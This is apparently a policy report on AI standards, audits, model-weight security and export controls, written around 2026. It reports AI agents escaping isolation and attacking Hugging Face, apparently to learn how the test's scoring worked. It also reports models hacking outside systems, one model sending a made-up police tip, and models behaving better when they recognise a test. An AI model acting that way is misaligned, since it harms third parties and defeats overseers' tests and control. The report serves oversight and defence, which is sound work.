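Government buyers can make a standard binding without a new law by writing it into contracts. Since 2017, Pentagon contracts have required companies that handle sensitive data to follow a NIST security publication. Contractors mostly assessed themselves until November 2025, when the Pentagon began phasing in a certification programme. Insurers can also push companies to follow a standard by refusing cover or charging more if they don't. The American start-up AIUC audits AI agents against its own standard and offers insurance to companies that pass.

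Courts use standards as evidence of what a careful company would have done. Following one helps a defendant but doesn't guarantee a win. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for lacking working radios, although most tug owners did not provide them either. An AI developer could likewise lose a case despite meeting its industry's standard, if a judge found the whole industry careless.

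### Europe's late standards and its code of practice

In the EU, following a harmonised standard gives a company a "presumption of conformity", which regulators can still rebut with evidence. The AI Act's drafters relied on such standards for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The standards came late:

- May 2023: The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects by 30 April 2025.
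- 2025: The two bodies miss that date and a later one in August.
- October 2025: They agree to let the most delayed drafts skip the final vote if they pass the public enquiry, and aim to finish the main standards by the end of 2026.
- November 2025: The Commission proposes postponing the high-risk duties.
- July 2026: The postponement becomes law. Duties for uses such as hiring and credit scoring move from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and duties for AI inside products such as medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

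The postponement did not change the duties for general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. That was only a year after the Act entered into force, and no committee could have finished a standard by then, so the Act provided for a code of practice in the meantime. Thirteen independent experts appointed by the Commission began work in September 2024 and published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, after about 1,000 participants had commented on the drafts. The experts could work much faster than a standards committee because they did not need the agreement of national bodies.

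A developer may use the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but the code does not give a presumption of conformity, so the Commission can still find that the developer's measures fall short. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, and Meta refused. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which commits developers of the largest models to write a safety framework, define which risks they will accept, evaluate each model and protect its weights.

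The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, including with fines, since 2 August 2026. It mainly checks whether signatories keep to the code, and can take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. A company that did not sign has to explain its own measures and can expect more requests for information. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

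| Instrument | Who writes it | What it covers | Legal effect | Usual check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Experts from national standards bodies | A management system for AI, with a list of 38 controls | None by itself | Private certification |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | NIST staff, after public comment | Advice on governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks | None by itself; supports a defence in Texas | Self-declaration |
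| European standards for high-risk AI | Experts in CEN and CENELEC, at the Commission's request | Subjects such as risk management, data quality, accuracy and cybersecurity | Presumption of conformity once the Official Journal lists the standard | The provider's own assessment; an outside body for many products |
| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Experts appointed by the Commission | Transparency, copyright, safety and security | An accepted way to demonstrate compliance | The Commission's AI Office, with some outside evaluation |

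### Process standards and performance standards

A process standard specifies what a company should do, such as keep a risk register, which lists known risks and names the person responsible for each. An auditor can check that the register exists and that managers review it, but a company can keep an excellent register without reducing the risks in it. A performance standard specifies a result, such as passing a particular test, and lets the company decide how to achieve it.

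The four instruments in the table consist mostly of process requirements. Anthropic obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, and by September 2026 it had disclosed four incidents in which its models hacked outside systems. The certificate may have been justified, but a customer would have been wrong to take it as evidence that the models would not do this.

Performance standards are harder to satisfy with paperwork alone, but companies can design products for the test. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and run cleaner during it. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. An AI developer might get misleadingly good results without intending to cheat, because recent models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave better.

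### From a vague duty to a testable clause

The White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement with six AI companies, contains a typical vague duty. The companies promise that their models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", in the wording that The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes. Nobody could fail an audit on this, because it doesn't define unintended access, set a test or say how often a model may fail. A regulator could write instead:

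> Before a developer lets a model use tools that can reach outside systems, an independent laboratory shall run the model on 300 tasks the developer has not seen. In each task, the model could reach its goal faster by entering a simulated system it has no permission to use. The model passes if it does not try to enter that system in any run.

The number of tasks determines how much a pass proves. If a model attempts a break-in with probability p on each task, it passes 300 independent tasks with probability (1 − p)^300. Setting this to 5% gives

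p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

A pass therefore gives 95% confidence that the model attempts a break-in on fewer than 1% of such tasks. A service that handles a million tasks a day could still have thousands of attempts daily if real tasks were as likely to prompt one as the test tasks. To show a rate below one in 100,000, the laboratory would need about 300,000 clean runs. It could automate most of the runs but would struggle to write that many realistic tasks.

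A company could still pass without making its product safer:

- It trains the model on similar tasks, so that the model behaves well only on those. The laboratory should write new tasks for each test and keep them secret.
- It submits a version with fewer tools or less thinking time than customers get. The clause should require the strongest version on sale.
- It resubmits the model until it passes by luck. A model that attempts a break-in on 0.5% of tasks has a 22% chance of passing once and a 72% chance of passing at least once in five tries. The laboratory should publish every attempt and add the results together.
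- It submits a model that gives up on hard tasks and restores the model's persistence after the test. The clause should set a minimum completion rate and require a new test after any material change.
- It keeps the model for internal use and calls the outside connections "research". The clause should cover internal use too, since the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 included unreleased models.

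None of these fixes helps if the model can distinguish the test from real work. The laboratory could replay real tasks with the private details removed and compare the results with logs from deployed models.

### Self-declaration and the White House Accord

The cheapest way to check compliance is to have developers declare that they comply and to investigate only when something looks wrong. This works for a duty to publish a document, because anyone can see whether the document exists. But outsiders can't tell from a declaration whether a company tested its model properly.

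President Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a one-page text in which each company promises internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive the reports.

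Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord establishes no common auditor or single testing method, and that the companies will meet to set standards themselves. Auditors are to assess whether the controls work "as intended", but for now each company decides what its own controls are intended to do. The Accord has no penalties. The Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as deceptive, but it would have to show what the company had promised, which is difficult because the wording is so loose.

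The government could give the auditors a firmer basis for their audits. In August 2026 it finalised its own voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had not published the text by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### Independent audits and who pays for them

In *United States*, the lawyer Jonathan Tam describes the yearly outside audits that Illinois will require from 2028 as compliance audits. Under state laws of this kind, the developer writes its own safety framework and a compliance auditor checks whether the developer followed it, so a company with an undemanding framework can pass every year.

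California has started by regulating the auditors. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, and SB 813, a framework for organisations that verify the safety of AI systems. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), an expert panel he had convened went further in November, calling on the state to set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. These measures would fix the weakness of a pure compliance audit, but the legislature still has to pass them.

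The panel also suggested that California license auditors and consider letting state officials assign them to companies. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had told state senators that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

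An experiment with pollution audits supports the idea of assigning auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution, and those firms reported many readings just under the legal limit. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues persuaded the regulator to assign auditors at random to some factories, pay them a fixed fee from a central fund and recheck some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The auditors in Gujarat had an agreed limit and a standard way to measure pollution, and AI auditors mostly lack equivalents. But if companies can influence measurements by choosing the auditor, they can probably also influence judgements about whether a safety framework is adequate.

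The main proposals in Congress give developers more say in choosing their evaluators. The FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would require each very large developer to retain a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The organisation would have access to unredacted records at any time and 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Anthropic's draft bill has the same 72-hour limit and would have evaluators register with the department, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* adds that a developer could pay its evaluator if the payment did not affect the evaluator's independence. The Gujarat results suggest that this condition is hard to meet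 unless someone other than the developer chooses the evaluator.

### Examiners inside the company

An examiner embedded at a company can question a decision before the company acts on it, whereas an annual audit reviews decisions already made. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every commercial reactor site and moves them after at most seven years so they don't become too close to the staff they oversee.

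Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed on 30 November 2026 that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) would start with government examiners and add private verifiers only once the market of verifiers was strong enough to resist the companies' influence.

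Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, also prefers government reviewers because outside testers lack the capacity and the security clearances, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Clearances matter most for biological and cyber risks, where the most informative tests may use classified knowledge. His American AI Security Act would give the National Security Agency 30 days to examine a new model, with the option of 30 more. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, which protects developers from delays but means an understaffed agency would approve models by default.

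### A proposal for hazard levels

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal from November, would combine embedded examiners with a common scale of AI hazard levels covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define the levels and the safeguards each one requires. They would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. The proposal names no author or congressional sponsor and contains no legislative text, so its political backing is unclear.

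Federal examiners would have full access to the company's facilities and models to check that the safeguards matched the level. AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions would need documented risk assessments and independent testing before use. Companies that knowingly concealed serious risks could face civil penalties.

The proposal borrows from two existing scales. The Energy Department sorts its nuclear facilities mainly by how much radioactive material they hold and how far harm from an accident could spread. The four biosafety levels for laboratories depend on how easily a microbe spreads, how severe the disease is and whether a treatment exists. Each biosafety level specifies working practices, equipment and building features. Anthropic modeled its own AI safety levels on the biosafety levels in 2023, but under the proposal the government would set the levels and the company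 could not revise them.

An AI model can become more dangerous when someone connects it to new tools, gives it more time to think or trains it further. Its hazard is therefore harder to rate than that of plutonium, which an inspector can weigh, or a microbe in a freezer, which stays about as dangerous as it was. A hazard level would have to apply to a model together with the tools and access its users have, and examiners would have to reassess the level when any of these changed.

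Six months is also very little time. In June, commenting on a different federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that experts had no agreed way to evaluate loss of control, or even cyber and biological capability, and that building the whole system would take several years. The European committees had almost two years to cover less novel subjects and still missed their deadline. Agencies could probably publish provisional levels in six months by using the tests that developers and government evaluators already run, and then revise the levels each year.

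### Industry influence, delay and trade

Companies know frontier models best, so any useful standard will draw on their work. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that, under the framework it reviewed, the government would develop its measurements together with the companies being measured. But excluding companies would produce tests that don't work on real systems. A better safeguard is to let them supply data and comment on drafts while a public body sets the pass mark and publishes its reasons. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups ask for government-set, binding standards along these lines. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would have NIST write measurable standards and would bar release until an independent audit confirmed compliance, according to Crowell & Moring's *Proposed AI Governance Framework* (2026).

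Delay does more damage when a new law removes old protections before the replacement is ready. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. If Congress did this before the Commerce Department had licensed any verifiers, developers could face neither a state check nor a working federal one. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement takes effect.

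Because tests of AI models are still immature, regulators have good reason not to ban or approve a model on the strength of one score, but less reason to delay regulation altogether, since tests improve when people use them and publish the failures. A regulator can begin by requiring developers to run certain tests and report the results, then set a pass mark once different laboratories get similar results from the same model. In November 2026, *Guardrails for growth*, from the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed independent verification of safety claims and pre-release safety evidence among ten gaps in the country's approach to AI.

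Standards can also become trade barriers. World Trade Organization rules require governments to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. The European committees still decided to write their own quality management standard, because the international one, ISO/IEC 42001, focuses on an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. China has its own mandatory standard for labelling AI-generated content, in force since September 2025. A developer that sells in all these markets may have to document the same model several times. Governments could remove much of that work by accepting test results from each other's accredited laboratories, even if they still disagreed about what counts as a pass.

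## Setting security requirements for AI developers

Anyone who steals a model can run it without the developer's safeguards, even if the model did well in testing. Some laws therefore require developers to secure their models as well as test them. The aim of security widened in 2026 because AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during training or testing.

### What developers need to protect

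*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) focuses on weights because they combine everything a developer has spent on chips, data and research. It cites a reported cost of $78 million to train GPT-4. A thief who had the weights would pay only to run the model, at an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. Weights are also easier to guard than a model's design, because they fill a huge file that few people need to read directly, while an engineer can memorize the design.

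Training methods are valuable too. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that someone can pass on a technique in a short conversation. They recommend dividing research into compartments so that few people know the whole method. Protecting methods from the most capable states could require isolated buildings and limits on travel and remote work, which would make it much harder for researchers to exchange ideas.

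Insiders have already stolen trade secrets from AI developers. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centres to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese technology companies.

An attacker can also tamper with a training run, for instance by planting data that gives the model a hidden flaw. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest level of protection, covers this threat. It also treats an AI model that sabotages research or copies itself out of the company as a kind of insider.

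### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by their skill, money and time, and defines a security level for each. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Most the attacker can put in | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One person, several days, $1,000 | Access controls, two-step login, regular updates |
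| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, logs of all access, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Few copies, no direct reading of the weights, checks on staff, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption during use, four layers |
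| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

RAND used published cases and interviews with 32 experts to list 38 ways to steal model weights, including software attacks, bribery and armed break-ins. A developer has to defend against every method its attacker could use, because even excellent software security doesn't stop an attacker from bribing an employee.

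Each level should stop most attacks by its class of attacker, but not all of them. RAND believes the leading state agencies can each run more than 100 routine operations a year. If one attempt had a 5% chance of success, 20 independent attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND describes the levels as a rough guide, not a compliance standard, so a regulator who wants to require SL3 must first turn it into requirements an inspector can check.

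### From SL2 to SL3

Suppose a developer at SL2 has a closed model the size of Llama 3.1 405B and must reach SL3. The model's weights are stored only on servers, but the whole development team can use them, and researchers may make extra copies. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks at that level.

RAND generally advises finishing one level before starting the next, but a developer short of time should begin the slowest measures early. A sensible order would be:

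1. Order machines that hold nothing but weights and security data, arrange guards and locked entrances for the data centre, and start checking suppliers. The developer should also start hiring people who have dealt with persistent, skilled hackers.
2. Find every copy of the weights, delete those nobody needs and move the rest to a few central places. Most other controls depend on this.
3. End direct access. Researchers can use approved software that returns results but not weights, a server that limits how much data leaves it, or an isolated network.
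4. Cut the number of people with access. RAND suggests at most 100 for the limited server, 50 for the isolated network and 20 who can copy the weights. Two people must approve any change to sensitive code.
5. Check the background of all employees, screen those with access every six months, and monitor how they use the weights.
6. Pay an elite outside team to attack the system, with some of its members playing disloyal employees.

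The limit on outgoing data shows how a measure can protect weights even from someone with access. At half a byte per weight, which often preserves most of a model's ability, a copy of this model takes up about 203 gigabytes. RAND gives 400 kilobytes per hour as an example of a limit, so copying the file would take

203 × 10^9 ÷ (4 × 10^5) ≈ 510,000 hours,

or 58 years. RAND also suggests that approved researchers could each take out 1 gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 such accounts. One researcher would need 17 years to remove the file, but an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need only four months. The developer should therefore also cap the total. RAND elsewhere suggests less than 1% of the weights per year, which 50 full quotas would far exceed.

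RAND doesn't estimate how long these measures would take or how much they would cost. The developer could probably cut permissions within weeks, while new machines and supplier checks could take many months. The measures would also slow research in several ways. Sensitive actions would wait for a security review, and production systems would need critical security updates within 7 days, compared with 21 at SL2. Popular tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings read the weights directly, so researchers, including some who work on safety, would have to adapt the tools or work on the isolated network.

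### Why SL5 needs government help

In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible at the time and expected developers to need help from the national security community to reach it. Thiergart and Tzfati's draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft.

Under the draft, developers would train and use their most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection. The buildings would follow US rules for rooms that hold top-secret intelligence, including shielding against radio signals that leak from equipment. Each set of machines with direct access to the model weights would stay in one building, and large transfers between buildings would travel on encrypted disks. Training sites that exchanged updates by disk once a day would do so about 38 times less often than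 the sites that trained INTELLECT-1. Thiergart and colleagues accept that training across several sites might become infeasible.

Companies can't obtain some of this protection with money alone. A company vetting a job applicant can interview former colleagues but can't search intelligence files for contacts with a foreign spy agency. The draft's five-tier vetting system is meant to come as close to a government clearance as a private company can, but the draft leaves open whether that is close enough. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that developers need counterintelligence support to detect infiltration by foreign states. It also argues that companies will spend too little on security, because each extra layer costs more while most of the benefit goes to the rest of society.

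Hardware is another obstacle to SL5. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor to keep other software out of their memory, and the chips' security does not cover physical attacks. New chip features take years to develop, so AI developers have to ask for them long before they need SL5.

Government help doesn't guarantee success. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches.

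### Duties in law and company promises

| Source | Security duty | Attackers covered | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately | Under the code, at least insiders and outsiders without state backing | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | Large developers publish and follow practices for securing unreleased weights | Internal and external, with no set strength | State attorney general |
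| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Close to California's | Close to California's | A new state office and the attorney general |
| Company frameworks | Stronger security for more capable models | Set by each company | Mostly the company itself |

The EU's code of practice is the most specific of these. Signatories must name the attackers they intend to stop and take measures such as encrypting weights, vetting staff and getting outside security reviews, or use other measures that achieve the same objectives. The code exempts any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since an attacker would gain little by stealing it.

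California lets each large developer decide how strong its security should be. Under the state's reporting rule, the theft of model weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer need not report that a foreign agency has secretly copied a model if no one is hurt. When an incident must be reported, California gives developers 15 days and New York gives them 72 hours. The EU code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and explicitly includes the theft of weights.

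Leading developers disclose little about how secure they are. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart noted that nobody had publicly stated the companies' security levels. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had adopted the ASL-3 standard, which was meant to stop most attackers without state backing. Shortly beforehand it had excluded sophisticated insiders from the standard, so ASL-3 was weaker than RAND's SL3. xAI claimed in August 2025 that it could stop a motivated attacker without state backing. In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind recommended SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it, but did not say which level Google had reached.

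No developer appears to have published an outside audit of its security against RAND's levels. Many hold general security certificates such as SOC 2, for which an auditor tests the controls the company has described. These certificates don't show whether the company could stop an attack by a crime syndicate.

The European Commission may find out more from the information requests it sent in August 2026, when its power to impose fines took effect. A developer that gives misleading answers risks the same maximum fine as one that breaks the rules. The EU AI Act protects trade secrets in the answers, so the public may learn little from them.

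### When the developer's own agents attack

OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of their hacking ability. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring software worked.

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of Mitiga, a cloud security company, counts about 30 reports of unauthorised actions by AI agents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. About half involved an outside party, with cases that included an Australian government health portal, US State Department forms and 15 systems that installed a malicious software package. He puts the true total at over 80, but that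 is his own tally, and his company sells help with such incidents.

Anthropic mainly blamed operational failures. Its test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with an outside evaluator, although the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. A company could meet every RAND requirement for preventing theft and still make this mistake.

Many measures that help prevent spies from stealing a model's weights also help prevent the model from sending them elsewhere itself. A strict limit on outgoing data, for example, hinders both. But guarding weights is not enough to contain an agent, which can do damage with a single short message. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had sent a made-up tip to the police in Philadelphia, and nobody noticed for 72 days.

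### The ten practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for developers who train or test AI agents. ExecutiveGov reports that they build on NIST's existing guide to handling cybersecurity incidents. National Law Review groups them by stage:

- Prepare (practices 1 and 2): Give agents only the access they need, send necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway, and expect agents to find any mistake in the setup. Leaders must accept the risk before a run starts.
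- Detect (3 and 4): Monitor the model, the software around it, the machines and the network. Keep the logs out of the agents' reach and set traps that reveal an escape.
- Respond (5 and 6): Shut down the agents involved, pause similar ones, cancel any passwords or keys they obtained and preserve the evidence.
- Recover (7): Restart only after confirming that the new controls would have caught the incident. Any retraining should avoid making the model's bad behaviour harder to detect.
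- Report (8 to 10): Tell the affected organisations, make the reports that the law requires, share further details with NIST and the NSA, and inform the public where appropriate.

The agencies also recommend that outside auditors assess the controls, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

Preserving evidence for investigators makes a model's weights harder to protect. Investigators need the weights and saved versions of the model to work out what happened in an incident, but the developer must guard every copy it keeps. It should store these copies under the same restrictions as its working copies.

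The practices focus on what the agencies call an "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's rules. If an agent obeys a command that an outsider hid in a web page, the agencies count the action as instructed, so it falls outside the definition. Such an action may be just as harmful, and the same access limits would help.

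The practices also do little to help victims. TechRadar reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and that Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, which would have left the Australians six days to secure the evidence. The Mitiga co-founder also objects that the practices don't include monitoring the accounts and access tokens that agents use to act in other companies' systems.

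The agencies focus more on developers than on companies that only use agents, although they say some practices may apply to those companies too. Companies using agents can also consult guidance that the United States and four allies issued earlier in the year. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) summarises its advice to introduce agents gradually and keep people in charge.

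To fill some of the gaps, NIST is considering a two-part update of its incident guide, with one part on cyberattacks and another on misuse and malfunctions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Participants in a NIST workshop warned that disconnecting one machine may not stop an agent that has access to many services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. They also wanted contracts to specify who must report an incident.

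### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights, by training another model on its answers (distillation). Even SL5 protection of the weights would not prevent this if the developer sold access to the model.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. That is an average of

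16,000,000 ÷ 24,000 ≈ 670 exchanges per account.

Spread over two months, this would be about 11 a day, which is normal for a regular user, so a limit on each account would catch hardly any of them. RAND therefore recommends looking for unusual patterns across all users as well as within each account. A developer can also verify customers' identities or hide the model's intermediate reasoning, but honest customers then lose some privacy or useful information.

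Congressmen Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act on 22 October 2026. It would have NIST and industry define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them. MeriTalk reports that NIST would have to start working with companies within 180 days and publish the standards within a year of completing them. The bill sets no deadline for completing them, so they could take years. Companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba could not take part. The bill is before the House science committee.

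Unauthorized copying of a model through its answers will be difficult to define. Companies routinely use one model's answers to test or train another, often with permission, and a researcher who sends thousands of questions to study a model's biases may look like a copier. The standards should therefore consider who controls the accounts and what the contract allows, as well as the number of questions. Publishing the detection methods in detail would help copiers evade them.

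### Guidance, rules or government protection

Voluntary guidance is quick to write and easy to revise. NIST and its partners published their guidance three months after the Hugging Face attack, and National Law Review expects it to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably. But a developer that falls behind its rivals can skip the expensive parts, and outsiders may not find out until something goes wrong.

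A RAND study of security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries found that effective systems need capable institutions, clear requirements, checks on compliance, and enforcement. California has enforcement but no minimum level of security. The October practices describe what to do, but nobody has to check or enforce them. The EU comes closest to having all four, although the Commission has not yet shown that it can judge a developer's defences.

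A legislature could require SL3 for models that would be dangerous if stolen, and have an outside team test the defences every year. It should also require developers to report stolen weights and agent break-ins within days, even if no one was hurt. Companies can reach SL3 themselves because it requires no secret government knowledge. Governments would have to help directly only at the highest levels, by vetting key staff, warning developers of foreign operations and helping to secure buildings. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) go further in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, arguing that Washington should treat the security of leading developers as a national responsibility rather than a business decision.

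Small firms could not afford elite attack teams and dedicated machines. Few of them have a model that a hostile state would struggle to get elsewhere, so an exemption like the one in the EU code would cover most of them. A small firm with a dangerous model is a harder case, because its size wouldn't deter a thief. It could rent space in a secure data centre shared by several developers, though such a site would be an attractive target.

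Security rules can also discourage developers from publishing model weights. RAND notes that once a developer has published its weights, guarding its own copy achieves nothing. A law that requires secrecy for certain models would therefore in effect ban their publication, and legislators should debate that ban openly instead of hiding it in a security rule. Outside researchers could still study closed models through the restricted software that SL3 requires, but only with the developer's permission.

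A government that directly protects AI companies gains power over them. Officials who decide which researchers may enter a building could exclude critics. Requiring US security clearances could also exclude many AI researchers in the country, because clearances normally require citizenship. Foreign customers might suspect that the government could read their data. A law could reduce these risks by giving rejected staff a right of appeal and barring the agencies that guard a site from using its models or directing its research.

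## Restricting who may use a finished model

Good security protects a model's weights from theft, but the developer can still sell access to almost anyone. A government that considers a finished model dangerous can try to restrict who uses it. The US Commerce Department did this in June 2026 by sending Anthropic a letter, and the company's two most powerful models went offline worldwide.

### How export law can reach a model

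US export rules cover goods, software and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use an item. The government can apply them to a model in several ways:

- Controls on weights: BIS can put model weights on its list of controlled technology, so that a developer needs a licence to send the file abroad.
- Deemed exports: Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If a French engineer reads a controlled file in San Francisco, the law treats it as a shipment to France. Permanent residents of the United States don't count as foreign.
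- "Is informed" letters: BIS can privately tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction, as it told Nvidia about the H20 in April 2025.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put model weights on the US export control list for the first time, under classification 4E091. It covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), developers needed a licence to send the weights to any country, and BIS would presume denial of every application. The rule excluded published weights, since a licence requirement is useless for a file that anyone can download.

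The control never had any practical effect. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, gives 15 May 2025 as the main compliance date, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced two days earlier that it would not enforce the rule. The classification remained in the regulations for another 18 months, until *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) rescinded the rule. Holland & Knight add that BIS also removed a companion provision for weights produced abroad. An American developer can now probably send its weights to most countries without a licence, unless BIS writes to it first.

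### The June 2026 case

Anthropic gave selected partners early access to a model called Mythos in April so they could strengthen their defences against cyberattacks, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. It released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, shortly before the government intervened.

- 12 June: Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tells Anthropic that it needs a licence before it gives any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. This includes Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic switches both models off for everyone.
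- 16 June: Bloomberg publishes the letter.
- 18 June: Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House send Lutnick 12 questions about it.
- 23 June: Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sues to overturn the order.
- 26 June: A second letter lets Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list, their foreign employees and its own. Fable 5 remains restricted.
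- 30 June: The department withdraws the licence requirement.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, says the shutdown lasted 19 days, which would mean normal service returned around 1 July. S&P Global (2026) describes the outcome as only a partial reversal.

The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but to keep serving only permitted users, Anthropic would have had to check the citizenship or residence status of every user, which it said it could not do at short notice. An internet address shows at most where a customer is, so it cannot distinguish a Canadian working in Chicago from an American there.

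According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, the administration says that Amazon reported a jailbreak (a way around the models' safeguards) and that Anthropic failed to respond seriously. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models. The law firm Mayer Brown cites reports that the jailbreak gave users unrestricted help finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them.

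Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave Congress a slightly different account in July. He would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he cited the testing centre now called CAISSI.

Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It wanted a process set in law that was "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts", and said the order did not meet that standard. In his second letter, Lutnick said the company had made significant progress and had committed to working with the government on protocols for future releases. Axios found it unclear how Anthropic had addressed the original concerns, so outsiders cannot tell whether the models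 became safer or the government accepted promises instead.

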